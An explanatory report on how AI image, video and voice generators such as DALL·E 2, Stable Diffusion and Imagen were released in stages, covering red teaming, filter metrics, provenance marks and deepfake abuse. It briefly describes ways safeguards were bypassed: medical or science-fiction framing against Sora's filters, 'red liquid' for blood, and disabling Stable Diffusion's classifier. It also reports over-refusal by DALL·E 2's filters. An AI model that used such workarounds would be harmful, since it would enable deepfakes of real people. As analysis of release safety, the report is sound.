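# Staged release of AI image, video and voice generators: from invited testers to consumer apps

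## What staged release is and how it works

Staged release means opening an AI system to users in steps, with time between the steps to look for problems and fix them. Developers often use it for systems that generate images, video, voices or interactive worlds, which can produce convincing footage of real people doing things they never did. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its image generator DALL·E 2 this way in 2022. It began in the spring with 200 artists, researchers and other people it trusted, then let in about 1,000 more users a week, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 20 July it started inviting a million people from its waiting list and selling extra credits to those who wanted more images, according to *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). On 28 September it dropped the waiting list and let anyone eligible sign up.

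Until that last step, DALL·E 2 had invite-only access, meaning that only people invited by the developer or an existing user could use it. General availability means that anyone eligible can sign up without an invitation or a waiting list, although the eligibility rules may still exclude children or whole countries. "Research preview" is a developer's label for an early version offered for learning and feedback. OpenAI calls the wider approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing early, watching use and adjusting safeguards as access grows.

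The labels have no fixed technical or legal meaning, and each company defines its own. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* places a research preview earlier in development than a beta. Google Cloud has a "Preview" stage, which lasts about six months on average and carries no promise of technical support. At the code-hosting company GitHub, a "public preview" is announced publicly but may still have a waiting list, as GitHub (2024) explained when it renamed its stages. DALL·E 2, by contrast, kept the name "beta" after its waiting list had gone, as PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022) noted. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a label about who can get in, and it is more useful to look at what the developer has limited.

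### What a developer can limit

Developers can stage a release by limiting six things: who gets access, how many people get it, which features they can use, which countries they can use it in, which channel they use it through, and how much each user can generate.

OpenAI chose mostly researchers, academics, journalists and artists as its first DALL·E 2 testers, Michigan Public (2022) reported. More than 100 outside testers had tested ChatGPT's more expressive voice before OpenAI began releasing it in July 2024. The company first gave it to a small number of paying subscribers and hoped to reach the rest of them by the autumn, according to Axios (2024).

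A developer can release a system but hold back some of its features. When OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in December 2024, it at first let only a small pilot group upload pictures of people, because photographs of real faces can be used to make deepfakes. The launch also excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (OpenAI, *Sora is here*, 2024). Developers enforce age and country limits by blocking IP addresses, checking accounts or relying only on terms of use. These methods vary in reliability, and collecting the data for them raises privacy problems (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025).

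A developer may release a model through its own app or website, through an interface that other companies' software can call (an API), or as a download of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI opened the API for DALL·E 2 on 3 November 2022, five weeks after it dropped the waiting list (OpenAI, *DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). Developers may also limit how much each user can generate. DALL·E 2 users received 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and the basic Sora subscription covered up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. Quotas slow down anyone who wants to mass-produce harmful material. But they also keep servers from overloading (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023), so a low quota at launch is not in itself evidence of caution.

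As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten any of these limits again by slowing users down, blocking an account or switching a feature off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the term "structured access" to the researcher Shevlane. The term describes arrangements in which the developer offers capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. But the developer cannot control the files that users have already made. Digital Trends reported that a leak of access to Sora in November 2024 lasted only about three hours, but users had posted clips by then.

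Downloadable weights are the exception, because anyone who has the file can copy it, share it and run it on private hardware. The developer receives no requests, so it has no logs to read and no accounts to block. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) lists as a separate risk that a developer cannot decommission a model once it has released the weights or lost them in a security breach. Most safeguards are also outside the weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) treats safety measures as an attribute of the whole system around a model, including its filters and interface. A person who downloads only the model does not get the rest of that system.

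The developer of an open-weight model still has some weaker tools. It can remove the file from hosting sites, which reduces the model's reach, and it can forbid certain uses in a licence, which is hard to enforce. It can also stage the steps before the download. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes beta tests and hosted customisation as ways to find misuse and patch it while that is still possible. It also finds that developers of popular open-weight video generators rarely report how they handle the risk of sexual deepfakes.

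### GPT-2 and the scale from closed to open

In AI, staged release goes back to the weights of a text generator, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger models write more coherent text, and the company feared that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It used the nine months between the first and last releases for research. Staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Four outside institutions studied how readily readers fall for machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and whether software could detect its output.

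Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, though this discussion had declined by mid-May, and found no direct misuse there. They noted that monitoring public forums could not rule out misuse by state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals, who are hard to observe. OpenAI also could not have kept the largest model scarce for long, because students at two universities replicated GPT-2 and one group published a similar model.

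The term "staged release" covers two different approaches, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 and DALL·E 2. It released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions and could not take back any of them once they were out. It kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers and gave more people access over time, so a mistake at one stage was easier to correct.

Irene Solaiman led the GPT-2 report at OpenAI and later moved to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In 2023, she arranged the options for releasing an AI model on a six-level scale, and each level has drawbacks.

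| Level | What outsiders get | Reason for | Reason against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Strongest control over misuse | Only the developer can study the system, and samples may flatter it | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access over a set period | Time for monitoring and for research on harms | Weights can leak between stages, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022 | GPT-2 |
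| Hosted | Prompts in, results out, on the developer's servers | Many kinds of people can try it, and the developer can revoke access | Little room for outside research | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access for outside software, sometimes with customisation | More research, with tracking and rate limits | The developer still decides what outsiders can examine | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Thorough outside research | Misuse is hard to track, and users can disable filters | Meta's OPT-175B |
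| Fully open | Everything, including training data | Widest research and participation | Controls are hard to enforce, and others can build dangerous versions | BLOOM |

Solaiman weighs both the risk of misuse and the concentration of power, since a closed system leaves a few rich companies to decide what the technology does and who may check it. On this view, a long private test has a drawback even if nothing goes wrong during it.

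Staged release doesn't fit neatly on the scale because it moves a system along it, and a developer can stop at any point. Stable Diffusion's developer planned to move from hosted access to a download, while DALL·E 2 went from hosted access to an API and no further. The scale also leaves out how easy a system is to use, a subject Solaiman returned to in 2025 with colleagues from several organisations. Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it locally took at least eight graphics chips, costing about $200,000 in total. By contrast, simple apps built on image models have let people without technical skill, including minors, make sexual deepfakes. The basic idea has lasted despite these gaps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release to limited user groups among the choices that can substantially affect how much risk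 a model creates.

### Evidence before access widens

A pause between stages is useful only if the developer learns something from it. Before giving more people access, the developer can draw on red teaming, automated tests and records of what early users did.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system produce forbidden or harmful output. They are good at finding weaknesses the developer had not thought of. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that red teamers weakened the first Sora's safeguards against sexual content by placing requests in a medical or science-fiction setting, and that OpenAI then built additional safeguards. (A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards.) Such a finding proves that a weakness exists but does not show how often ordinary users will find it, and a red team that finds nothing may have looked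 in the wrong places.

Automated tests measure how often the safeguards work. The developer collects prompts that should provoke violations, runs them through the system and uses software to grade the results. The two most important measures are recall, the share of violating items that the safeguards catch, and the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that they block. Suppose a test contains four requests that break the rules and six that are harmless, and the safeguards block three of the four and one of the six. Recall is then 3/4, or 75%, and the over-refusal rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Some developers instead report the share of harmless items that pass, which is 5/6, or about 83%, in this example. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) does this.

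The two numbers need to be read together, because a filter that blocks all ten requests has perfect recall but is useless. The trade-off appeared when OpenAI tested a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for the first Sora. The classifier was meant to recognise real children in images. It caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children, a recall of 97.9%, but it also flagged 323 of 1,050 pictures of fictitious children, such as cartoons, which the rules allowed.

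The choice of prompts limits what these tests can show. OpenAI designs the prompts to cause trouble, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) warns that the results do not represent how often such prompts arise in real use. Recall of 96% means that 400 of every 10,000 violating requests get through, but the developer cannot learn from the test whether to expect a hundred violating requests a day or a million. The prompts are also fixed, whereas people who want to evade a filter keep trying new ones. The grading software also makes mistakes, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges.

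Records of early use are closer to real-life use. Before launching Sora in 2024, OpenAI could learn from more than 500,000 requests made by over 300 early users. Such records show what people want from a system and which harmless requests its filters block. But invited users whose names the developer knows have little reason to attempt fraud or harassment, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how strangers will behave. Logs also don't show how people use the output outside the service. OpenAI gives the example of a video of a protest, which may be legitimate fiction until somebody presents it as news.

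None of this evidence can come from the general public, which does not yet have access. This is probably the best argument for widening access in steps. Each group resembles the eventual users more than the last one did, and, as Gipiškis and colleagues note, a flaw found while the group is small may do less harm.

### The safety stack

The safety stack is the set of filters around a generator that check a request from start to finish. Before any picture or video is generated, classifiers and lists of forbidden terms check the prompt, and the system refuses any request they flag. Another check examines any images or video the user uploads. Sora compared every upload with known child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI reported confirmed matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. ChatGPT Images 2.5 also analyses the prompt and the upload together, because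 an innocent photograph and an innocent-looking instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit.

The output check examines the finished result before the user sees it. For Sora 2, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content rules scanned video frames, audio transcripts and descriptions of the scene. Having several checks helps because one may catch what another misses, though their failures are not independent. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard mode, 685 pictures broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught another 60, which left 27. About 20 would have escaped both checks if their misses had been unrelated, so some violations are evidently hard for every check to catch.

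In account enforcement, the developer looks for patterns of misuse across a user's requests, then removes content or suspends the account. It relies on reports from other users, automated detection and human review. Enforcement happens only after the misuse, and the developer must be able to tie requests to an account, so the developer also loses this safeguard when people download the model and run it themselves.

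Provenance signals, the last part of the stack, are marks that travel with a file and show that AI made it. They can be visible watermarks, invisible watermarks or C2PA metadata, which is a signed record of origin in an industry-standard format. Metadata can carry more detail, but uploading the file, changing its format or taking a screenshot can destroy it. An invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the image itself and survives more of this handling, so OpenAI began using both for images in May 2026, as *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. OpenAI's public checking tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds no signal, because the file may have lost its marks or come from a generator that never added any. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* calls the absence of marks from such generators a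 significant limitation. Even a mark that survives shows only a file's origin, which is of little help to a person in a sexual deepfake that every viewer already knows is fake.

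## DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in 2022

Three AI image generators opened to the general public between July and September 2022. OpenAI took almost six months to move DALL·E 2 from its first chosen testers to open sign-up. Midjourney, made by a company of the same name, spent nearly five months as an invite-only test on the chat service Discord. Stability AI, a start-up, planned a staged release for Stable Diffusion, but the model's weights leaked when only researchers were supposed to have them, and within days the company published them for anyone to download. Because the three systems did similar things, the way they were released probably explains part of the difference in what happened afterwards.

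### DALL·E 2's first testers

DALL·E 2 turned a typed phrase such as "a corgi on a beach" into a realistic picture (Kahn, *Move over, Photoshop*, 2022). In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team it. One of their main suggestions was to open it at first only to trusted users, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI took the advice, and when it announced the system on 6 April, it let about 400 people use it, for non-commercial purposes only.

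Few of these people were independent of the company. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* gives OpenAI's own breakdown of the 400 as 200 employees, ten creative professionals, a few researchers (about 25, given the other figures) and 165 "company friends", who included board members, some Microsoft staff, and friends and relatives of employees. OpenAI later described its first users as 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, which probably means the 200 who were not employees. If so, more than four in five of them had a personal or business tie to the company.

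OpenAI limited the DALL·E 2 preview to 400 people so that staff could review the generated images themselves and study possible misuse. It conceded that a hand-picked preview was not inclusive and might favour certain groups, but considered limited access the right starting point.

OpenAI already knew about several faults in DALL·E 2. Its system card showed that requests for lawyers or flight attendants produced stereotyped pictures. OpenAI had also removed violent and sexual images from the training data to make the model less able to produce them. But removing the sexual images made DALL·E 2 generate fewer women overall, probably because so many of those images showed women. When Vice asked in April about racist and sexist results, a spokesperson pointed to the safeguards and added that only selected users who had accepted the content policy had access. OpenAI was therefore using limited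 access as a safeguard as well as a way to gather information.

Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, defended the preview to Vox by saying "there's a lot you can't predict". Vox doubted that this justified even a limited launch, since OpenAI already knew about many of the problems. Some experts wanted developers to fix known faults before releasing anything more. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, said the field lacked standard measures of bias, so nobody could say how much a system had to improve before more people used it.

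### The figures from May 2022

On 18 May OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and it published more evidence for this step than for any other. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had created over 3 million images. The system had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations and deactivated accounts over them. OpenAI had also improved its text filters and adjusted its automated detection. It still asked users, as it had in the first weeks, not to share photorealistic images that included faces.

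Jang did not report how many of the 3 million images users had downloaded or shared, so the percentages give only an upper limit. If users had downloaded or shared all of them, the system would have flagged at most 1,500 (0.05%), and reviewers would have confirmed about 450 of those (30%). The real totals were probably lower, since people discard many of the pictures they generate.

By late September users were making 2 million images a day. If they had shared all of them and behaved like the early testers, the system would have flagged up to 1,000 images a day and reviewers would have confirmed about 300. The reviewers would have received as many flags in a day and a half as in the whole six-week preview. They also had to look through the images that nobody had flagged. Users made three million images during the preview, or about 71,000 a day. At five seconds an image, a dozen or so people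 could look at all of them in an eight-hour day, but 2 million a day would take about 350 people. Human review was practical when OpenAI capped the preview at 400 users, but not for a mass audience.

The 0.05% also excludes violations that the detection system missed, so it isn't the share of images that broke the rules. Suppose reviewers confirmed 450 violations. If the system caught 90% of all violations (its recall), there were 500 in total. If it caught only 30%, there were 1,500. The published figures would be the same in both cases. OpenAI could have estimated recall by having people check a random sample of unflagged images, but Jang gave no recall figure.

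Jang also did not separate serious violations from minor ones. The content rules forbade pornography and hateful images, but also ballot boxes and protests, so 450 violations could have been all attempts at abuse or mostly harmless pictures of elections. The rates also came from a friendly group of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* said it was difficult to predict how the system would behave when hundreds of thousands of people were generating tens of millions of images. The May figures are decent evidence that the first users were seldom caught breaking the rules, and they were enough to support OpenAI's decision to add another thousand people and watch what happened.

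### From a thousand a week to open sign-up

On 20 July, OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people to use DALL·E 2 over the coming weeks. At the earlier rate of 1,000 people a week, it could have added at most 9,000 since 18 May. It also began charging $15 for 115 extra prompts, each returning about four images. It dropped its ban on commercial use, so users could sell their pictures, including those made during the preview.

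OpenAI justified this step mainly by listing new safeguards. The system now rejected uploaded images containing realistic faces and refused attempts to create likenesses of public figures. OpenAI also used what it called "advanced techniques" to stop the model from producing photorealistic faces of real individuals. In May it had relied partly on asking users not to share realistic faces. By July it had added technical barriers, which a larger and less friendly public made necessary. The block on uploads was especially important for private people, because a model may have learned a celebrity's face from its training data but usually needs a photograph to copy a stranger's.

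OpenAI also changed DALL·E 2 to address stereotypes that early users had flagged. When a prompt described a person without mentioning race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system now produced a more varied set of people. OpenAI reported that in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It gave no other figure for the July safety changes, and this one is hard to interpret without a starting point, because a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold.

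OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Researchers soon noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to be secretly adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database. If they were right, OpenAI had changed the prompts but not the model's own associations. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder told The Daily Beast that this was still "better than nothing", because the output is what people see.

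Users could also get around the filters. Those who could not get a picture of blood got something similar by typing "red liquid", according to Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?*, a report published on the day of the million invitations. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that with a million new users, deeply troubling examples would eventually appear. Joanne Jang, DALL·E's product manager, said there were still "a lot of unknown unknowns". It was then unclear whether OpenAI would ever open the system fully, but it did so ten weeks later.

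The filters also blocked harmless requests. Robert Grimm, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, got access in late July and typed "The crucified pope, painting by Francis Bacon", combining two of the painter's best-known themes. The system refused and warned that further violations might lead to an automatic suspension. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) objects that the warning did not explain which rule the prompt had broken, and that the policy disallowed all political and health content regardless of context. Grimm writes as an aggrieved user, and one refused prompt cannot establish an over-refusal rate. OpenAI wrote that its filters had become more accurate while still allowing creative expression, but it published no over-refusal rate or other figures that would let anyone check.

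Grimm also found from Reddit posts that users who received tens of warnings in as many minutes seemed sure to lose their accounts. This rule would stop persistent abusers, but also curious outsiders testing where the filters failed. OpenAI's strict enforcement therefore deprived it of some of the information that a wider release was supposed to bring.

On 28 September, when more than 1.5 million people were already using DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed the waiting list. It said real-world use had helped it make the filters "more robust" against sexual, violent and other forbidden content and build new ways to detect misuse, but it did not update the flag rate from May. OpenAI thus published less evidence as it widened access. It had justified adding a thousand users a week with a flag rate and a confirmation rate, and inviting a million people with a list of fixes and one ratio. For open sign-up,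 it gave only a general assurance.

OpenAI opened DALL·E to outside software on 3 November, when it had more than 3 million users making over 4 million images a day. Microsoft was already building DALL·E into its Designer app and Bing, while smaller customers used it for fashion design and photo decorations. OpenAI gave developers built-in filters for hate symbols, gore and other content, and said the filters drew on what it had learned from its own users.

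Until early November, OpenAI owned every DALL·E 2 image and licensed it to the user, who lost the rights if they broke the rules. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company kept ownership mainly to enforce its content policy. OpenAI then transferred ownership to users, citing improvements in its safety systems, but customer support told Grimm that the new terms also covered images made before those improvements. Grimm points out that better filters cannot have made the older images safer. The loss to safety was probably small, though, because OpenAI would first have had to find an offending image among millions.

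As far as outsiders can tell, the worst predictions for DALL·E 2 did not come true. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that researchers later bypassed the safeguards and produced some sexual content, but finds no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 successfully and at scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular people. This is the most important fact in favour of how OpenAI released it, but it doesn't show how much the stages helped. OpenAI had also filtered the training data, kept the model on its own servers and blocked uploads of faces. Those measures might have worked just as well if OpenAI had opened the system to everyone in April, although the stages gave it time to improve some of them.

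### Midjourney's open beta

Midjourney began testing on a private Discord server in late February or early March 2022, and people could apply for an invitation on its website, according to Know Your Meme. Its pictures spread widely on social media in June. In July the company opened the beta to everyone. David Holz, its chief executive, told users that it would try this for 24 hours, and Vice described the rush of newcomers as a stress test. A one-day trial can show whether the servers can handle the load, but misuse usually takes longer to come to light because someone has to make a harmful picture, spread it and be caught.

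New Midjourney users got 25 free prompts, The Decoder's *Midjourney* reported. Like OpenAI, the company kept its model on its own servers. It later ended the free trials, and until August 2024 only paying subscribers could use Midjourney, according to Digital Trends' *Midjourney is now free for everyone*. Charging for access can discourage casual misuse, because a person whose account is suspended has to pay again, but it also brings in money.

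Midjourney's new website also opened in stages. At first, only people who had generated at least 10,000 images through Discord could use it. On 21 August 2024 the company opened the site to everyone and brought back free trials, again with 25 images each, though only "temporarily", according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Launches Website Interface For its AI Image Generator* (2024). Access to Midjourney had by then gone from invited users to everyone, then to paying customers, and back to everyone for a while.

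### Stable Diffusion's release and leak

Before releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI tested it with more than 10,000 beta testers, who were creating 1.7 million images a day, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. That is about 170 images per tester per day, whereas DALL·E 2's users averaged between one and two in September. The testing gave Stability AI plenty of material for learning about misuse.

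Stability AI used ratings from its earliest testers to build a tool that picked training images by how "beautiful" they were. It also wrote that it had used data from the beta to prepare a safe and ethical release, but it is unclear whether it looked for sexual misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* finds no report that the beta included red teaming for sexual deepfakes, or that the company red-teamed the model for sexual content at all. A test with 10,000 people who are mostly trying to make attractive pictures can miss a danger that a few red teamers would find quickly.

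The first stage of the release proper came on 10 August, according to Kirn's *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* (2022). Stability AI published the code and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Just over a thousand got access, and the model had none of the filters that kept DALL·E 2 from depicting public figures, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

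Solaiman recorded that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered hosted access. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan obtained the model before its release date and made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, which dates the incident to 17 August. Stability AI released the weights to everyone on 22 August.

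A leak was likely once the researchers received the file, since any one of a thousand people could share a copy that Stability AI had no way to recall. Solaiman calls restricted downloads technically unreliable for this reason, but adds that they still create some obstacles. Stability AI's restriction lasted only days. The company intended to publish the weights anyway, so the leak did not create a danger that the plan would have avoided, but it removed the time left to fix problems before the planned release.

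The company made few changes to the model in that time. The public version was the researchers' version with "a few extra training steps", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The new safeguards were a licence and a safety classifier. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence. The classifier came with the software by default and removed unwanted images, but Stability AI wrote that users could "readily" adjust its settings, and ActuIA reported that they could also switch it off.

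OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data, which changed what the model learned. That effect is stored in the weights, so it would survive a leak, at least until someone trained the model further. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, a huge collection gathered from the web. The data for its first versions included a substantial amount of pornography, and researchers found in 2023 that the collection also contained child sexual abuse material. The model could run on a good home graphics card, so anyone who disabled its safety classifier could privately generate images based on what it had learned from this material.

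*Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that the sexual images that followed were at first mostly of celebrities. Then DreamBooth, a method published in September 2022, let users teach a model a new face from three to five photographs. These could come from social media or a school yearbook, and other developers packaged the technique into simple "nudifier" apps. In September 2023, 34 providers of such services attracted more than 24 million visitors. Reports about generative AI to the child-protection hotline of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

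Stable Diffusion cannot account for all of this. The hotline figures cover all generative AI and include reports of grooming guides as well as images, and part of the rise may come from companies looking harder. Tools for undressing people in photographs had also existed since at least 2017. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* names Stable Diffusion and a later open-weight family, Flux, as the main models behind the surge in sexual deepfakes. Differences in capability do not easily explain the contrast with DALL·E 2, since both systems could produce photorealistic pictures in 2022.

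Stability AI and its partners had defended openness as a good in itself. The company wrote of "democratizing image generation", and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, expected the model to make billions of people more creative. A leader of LAION, the group behind the dataset, described its aims as "100% open. 100% free." The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, also saw the release of the whole model as the crucial difference from DALL·E. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), he welcomed it for practical reasons, because people could run the model on their own computers and use it commercially.

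Safety was also an argument for openness. Some academics criticised OpenAI for keeping DALL·E 2's training data secret, because outsiders could not work out what caused the model's stereotypes. Because LAION published its dataset, outside researchers were able to discover the abuse material in it. They could not check DALL·E 2's training data in the same way and had to trust OpenAI's account of its filtering.

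Stella Biderman, lead researcher at the open-source group EleutherAI, endorsed Stable Diffusion's release in Stability AI's announcement as a way to "enable scientific access to these emerging technologies". Three years later she co-authored *Video Deepfake Abuse*, which describes the model's safeguards as no substantial barrier to misuse. The two positions are compatible, because the paper criticizes developers for publishing weights without first cleaning the training data or building in protection. Stability AI could have done both before giving researchers the weights and still released the model openly.

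### Did competition set DALL·E 2's pace?

OpenAI attributed each widening of access to what it had learned about safety. A more sceptical reading is that competition from rivals forced it to open DALL·E 2. Checking this starts with the order of events, but the timeline now attached to OpenAI's September post is misleading. It dates the preview to March and the beta to June, while an archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2022) gives April and July, which match the announcements.

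| Date in 2022 | System | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Late February or early March | Midjourney | Invite-only test begins |
| 6 April | DALL·E 2 | Preview for about 400 people |
| 18 May | DALL·E 2 | Up to 1,000 new users a week |
| July | Midjourney | Open to everyone |
| 20 July | DALL·E 2 | A million invitations, paid credits |
| 10 August | Stable Diffusion | Weights go to researchers |
| 22 August | Stable Diffusion | Weights free to download |
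| 28 September | DALL·E 2 | Waiting list removed |
| 3 November | DALL·E 2 | Open to outside software |

Competition played some part at the beginning. Brundage told Vox that some of OpenAI's researchers were eager to release DALL·E 2 because they saw that "others were catching up". OpenAI also warned in its system card that the preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology. Even so, the company kept the first group of users small and widened it slowly in May, when neither Midjourney nor Stable Diffusion was open to the public.

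The sceptical reading fits July better. OpenAI went from inviting a thousand people a week to inviting a million shortly after Midjourney's pictures had become popular, and it published little evidence to justify so large an increase. But it is not certain which company widened access first. VentureBeat dates Midjourney's opening to mid-July, before OpenAI's announcement, while The Decoder says Midjourney followed OpenAI a week later. Both could be right, because Holz's 24-hour trial may have come before the lasting opening. Stable Diffusion's release cannot have triggered OpenAI's July decision, since its weights were not yet out, though OpenAI may have known that it was coming.

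By September, Stable Diffusion was a free alternative to DALL·E 2 that nobody could withdraw. OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release, and VentureBeat's coverage that day mentioned the growing number of more accessible rivals. Grimm suspects that Stable Diffusion also pushed OpenAI into giving up ownership of users' images, but calls this "pure speculation". The timing suggests that Stable Diffusion influenced both decisions, but OpenAI may already have planned to open access that autumn.

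Server capacity and money may also explain how OpenAI staged the release. Making images took so much computing power that OpenAI's managers worried about their servers melting down, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. During the preview, users could make only 50 images a day. When OpenAI sent out the million invitations, it gave each new user 50 free prompts for the first month, enough for about 200 images, and charged for more. A company short of computing power would limit free use this way as it let in more people, whether or not it had rivals or safety worries.

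Outsiders cannot separate these motives using the published record, because OpenAI never announced in advance what would count as safe enough. In May it said it hoped to add people faster "as we learn more and gain confidence in our safety system", but it named no flag rate, recall or other measure that would justify that confidence. If it had promised to remove the waiting list once its filters reached a certain recall, outsiders could have checked whether it kept that promise when Stable Diffusion appeared. Only internal records could settle the matter, such as test results from early July or the minutes of the meeting where OpenAI chose the date.

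OpenAI changed its filters and its rules on faces between stages, and it started widening access before its rivals did, so the claim that competition rather than safety evidence set the pace is too strong. Still, the evidence it published seems too thin to justify the two largest steps, and rivals probably influenced their timing. Stable Diffusion's release on 22 August also weakened the safety case for waiting, because a person who wanted to make a fake photograph of a politician no longer needed DALL·E 2. Each further week of OpenAI's waiting list kept out many harmless users and prevented less harm than it would have in April.

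## Imagen, Voice Engine and Genie 3: systems withheld or kept in small previews

Developers have held back some systems for much longer than OpenAI held back DALL·E 2. When Google announced its image generator Imagen in May 2022, it did not release the model or let the public try it freely. OpenAI revealed Voice Engine, which copies a person's voice, in March 2024, but let only a few partners use it. In August 2025 Google DeepMind showed Genie 3, which generates worlds that a user can move through, and opened it to a small group of academics and creators. All three projects later led to products, so readers can compare what the developers feared with what happened.

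### Imagen

In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) showed people pictures that Google's Imagen, DALL·E 2 and other systems had made from the same 200 prompts. The raters preferred Imagen's pictures for both quality and accuracy. The paper also explained why Google would release neither the code nor a public demo.

Google withheld Imagen partly because people might use it for harassment and misinformation, but its paper discussed the training data at greater length. Google had trained Imagen on about 860 million captioned images, roughly 400 million of them from LAION-400M, a public collection gathered from the web. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in that collection. Google had filtered part of its data, but it cited the audit in concluding that Imagen was not yet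 suitable for public use.

Google's own checks, which it called small-scale and preliminary, suggested that Imagen favoured people with lighter skin and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes. The paper gave no figures for either bias. To measure realism, Google had raters choose the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph with the same caption, so a perfect generator would win 50% of the time. Imagen won about 39% of the time overall and about 44% when the researchers left out captions that mentioned people. This weakness was a reason to delay a product but not to fear misuse, because a generator that draws unconvincing people is less useful for deepfakes.

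Saharia and colleagues recognised that secrecy had drawbacks and promised to look for a way to balance "the value of external auditing" against the risks of open access. Outsiders could not check the roughly 460 million training images from Google's internal collections, just as they could not check DALL·E 2's training data.

The project's website, Google Research's *Imagen*, offered a demo in which visitors clicked on words to build a sentence, such as a photo of a raccoon in a cowboy hat and red shirt riding a bike on a beach. The choices allow 360 sentences, all about animals, so Google could inspect the pictures for every sentence in advance. In November 2022 Google announced two more demos for AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its experimental systems. Users could describe a city in "City Dreamer" or design a monster in "Wobble", according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image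 demos* (2022). They first had to join a waiting list and receive an email from Google, as Digital Camera World's *Google's AI text-to-image generator is ready for public testing* explained. Gizmodo called these uses "extremely limited". Because the demos kept users away from Imagen's known faults in depicting people, Google could learn little about those faults from them.

Google became less cautious after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Synthedia's *Google Rolls Out Access to LLMs, Text-to-Image, Generative Code, and More* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, issued a "code red" in December 2022 and changed company policy. A month later, the New York Times reported that Google planned at least 20 new generative AI products for 2023. In July 2023, *Google Cloud expands availability of enterprise-ready generative AI* (Barkley, 2023) described Imagen as "generally available with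 an allowlist", but businesses needed approval from a Google sales representative to use it.

Ordinary people could first type their own prompts on 12 October 2023, about 17 months after the announcement, when Google added image generation to an experimental version of its search engine. The feature was open to adults in the United States who opted in and searched in English (Budaraju, 2023, *New ways to get inspired with generative AI in Search*). Engadget identified the generator as Imagen in *You can now generate AI images directly in the Google Search bar*. One possible benefit of the delay was that Google put a watermark and identifying metadata in every picture from the first day of this release.

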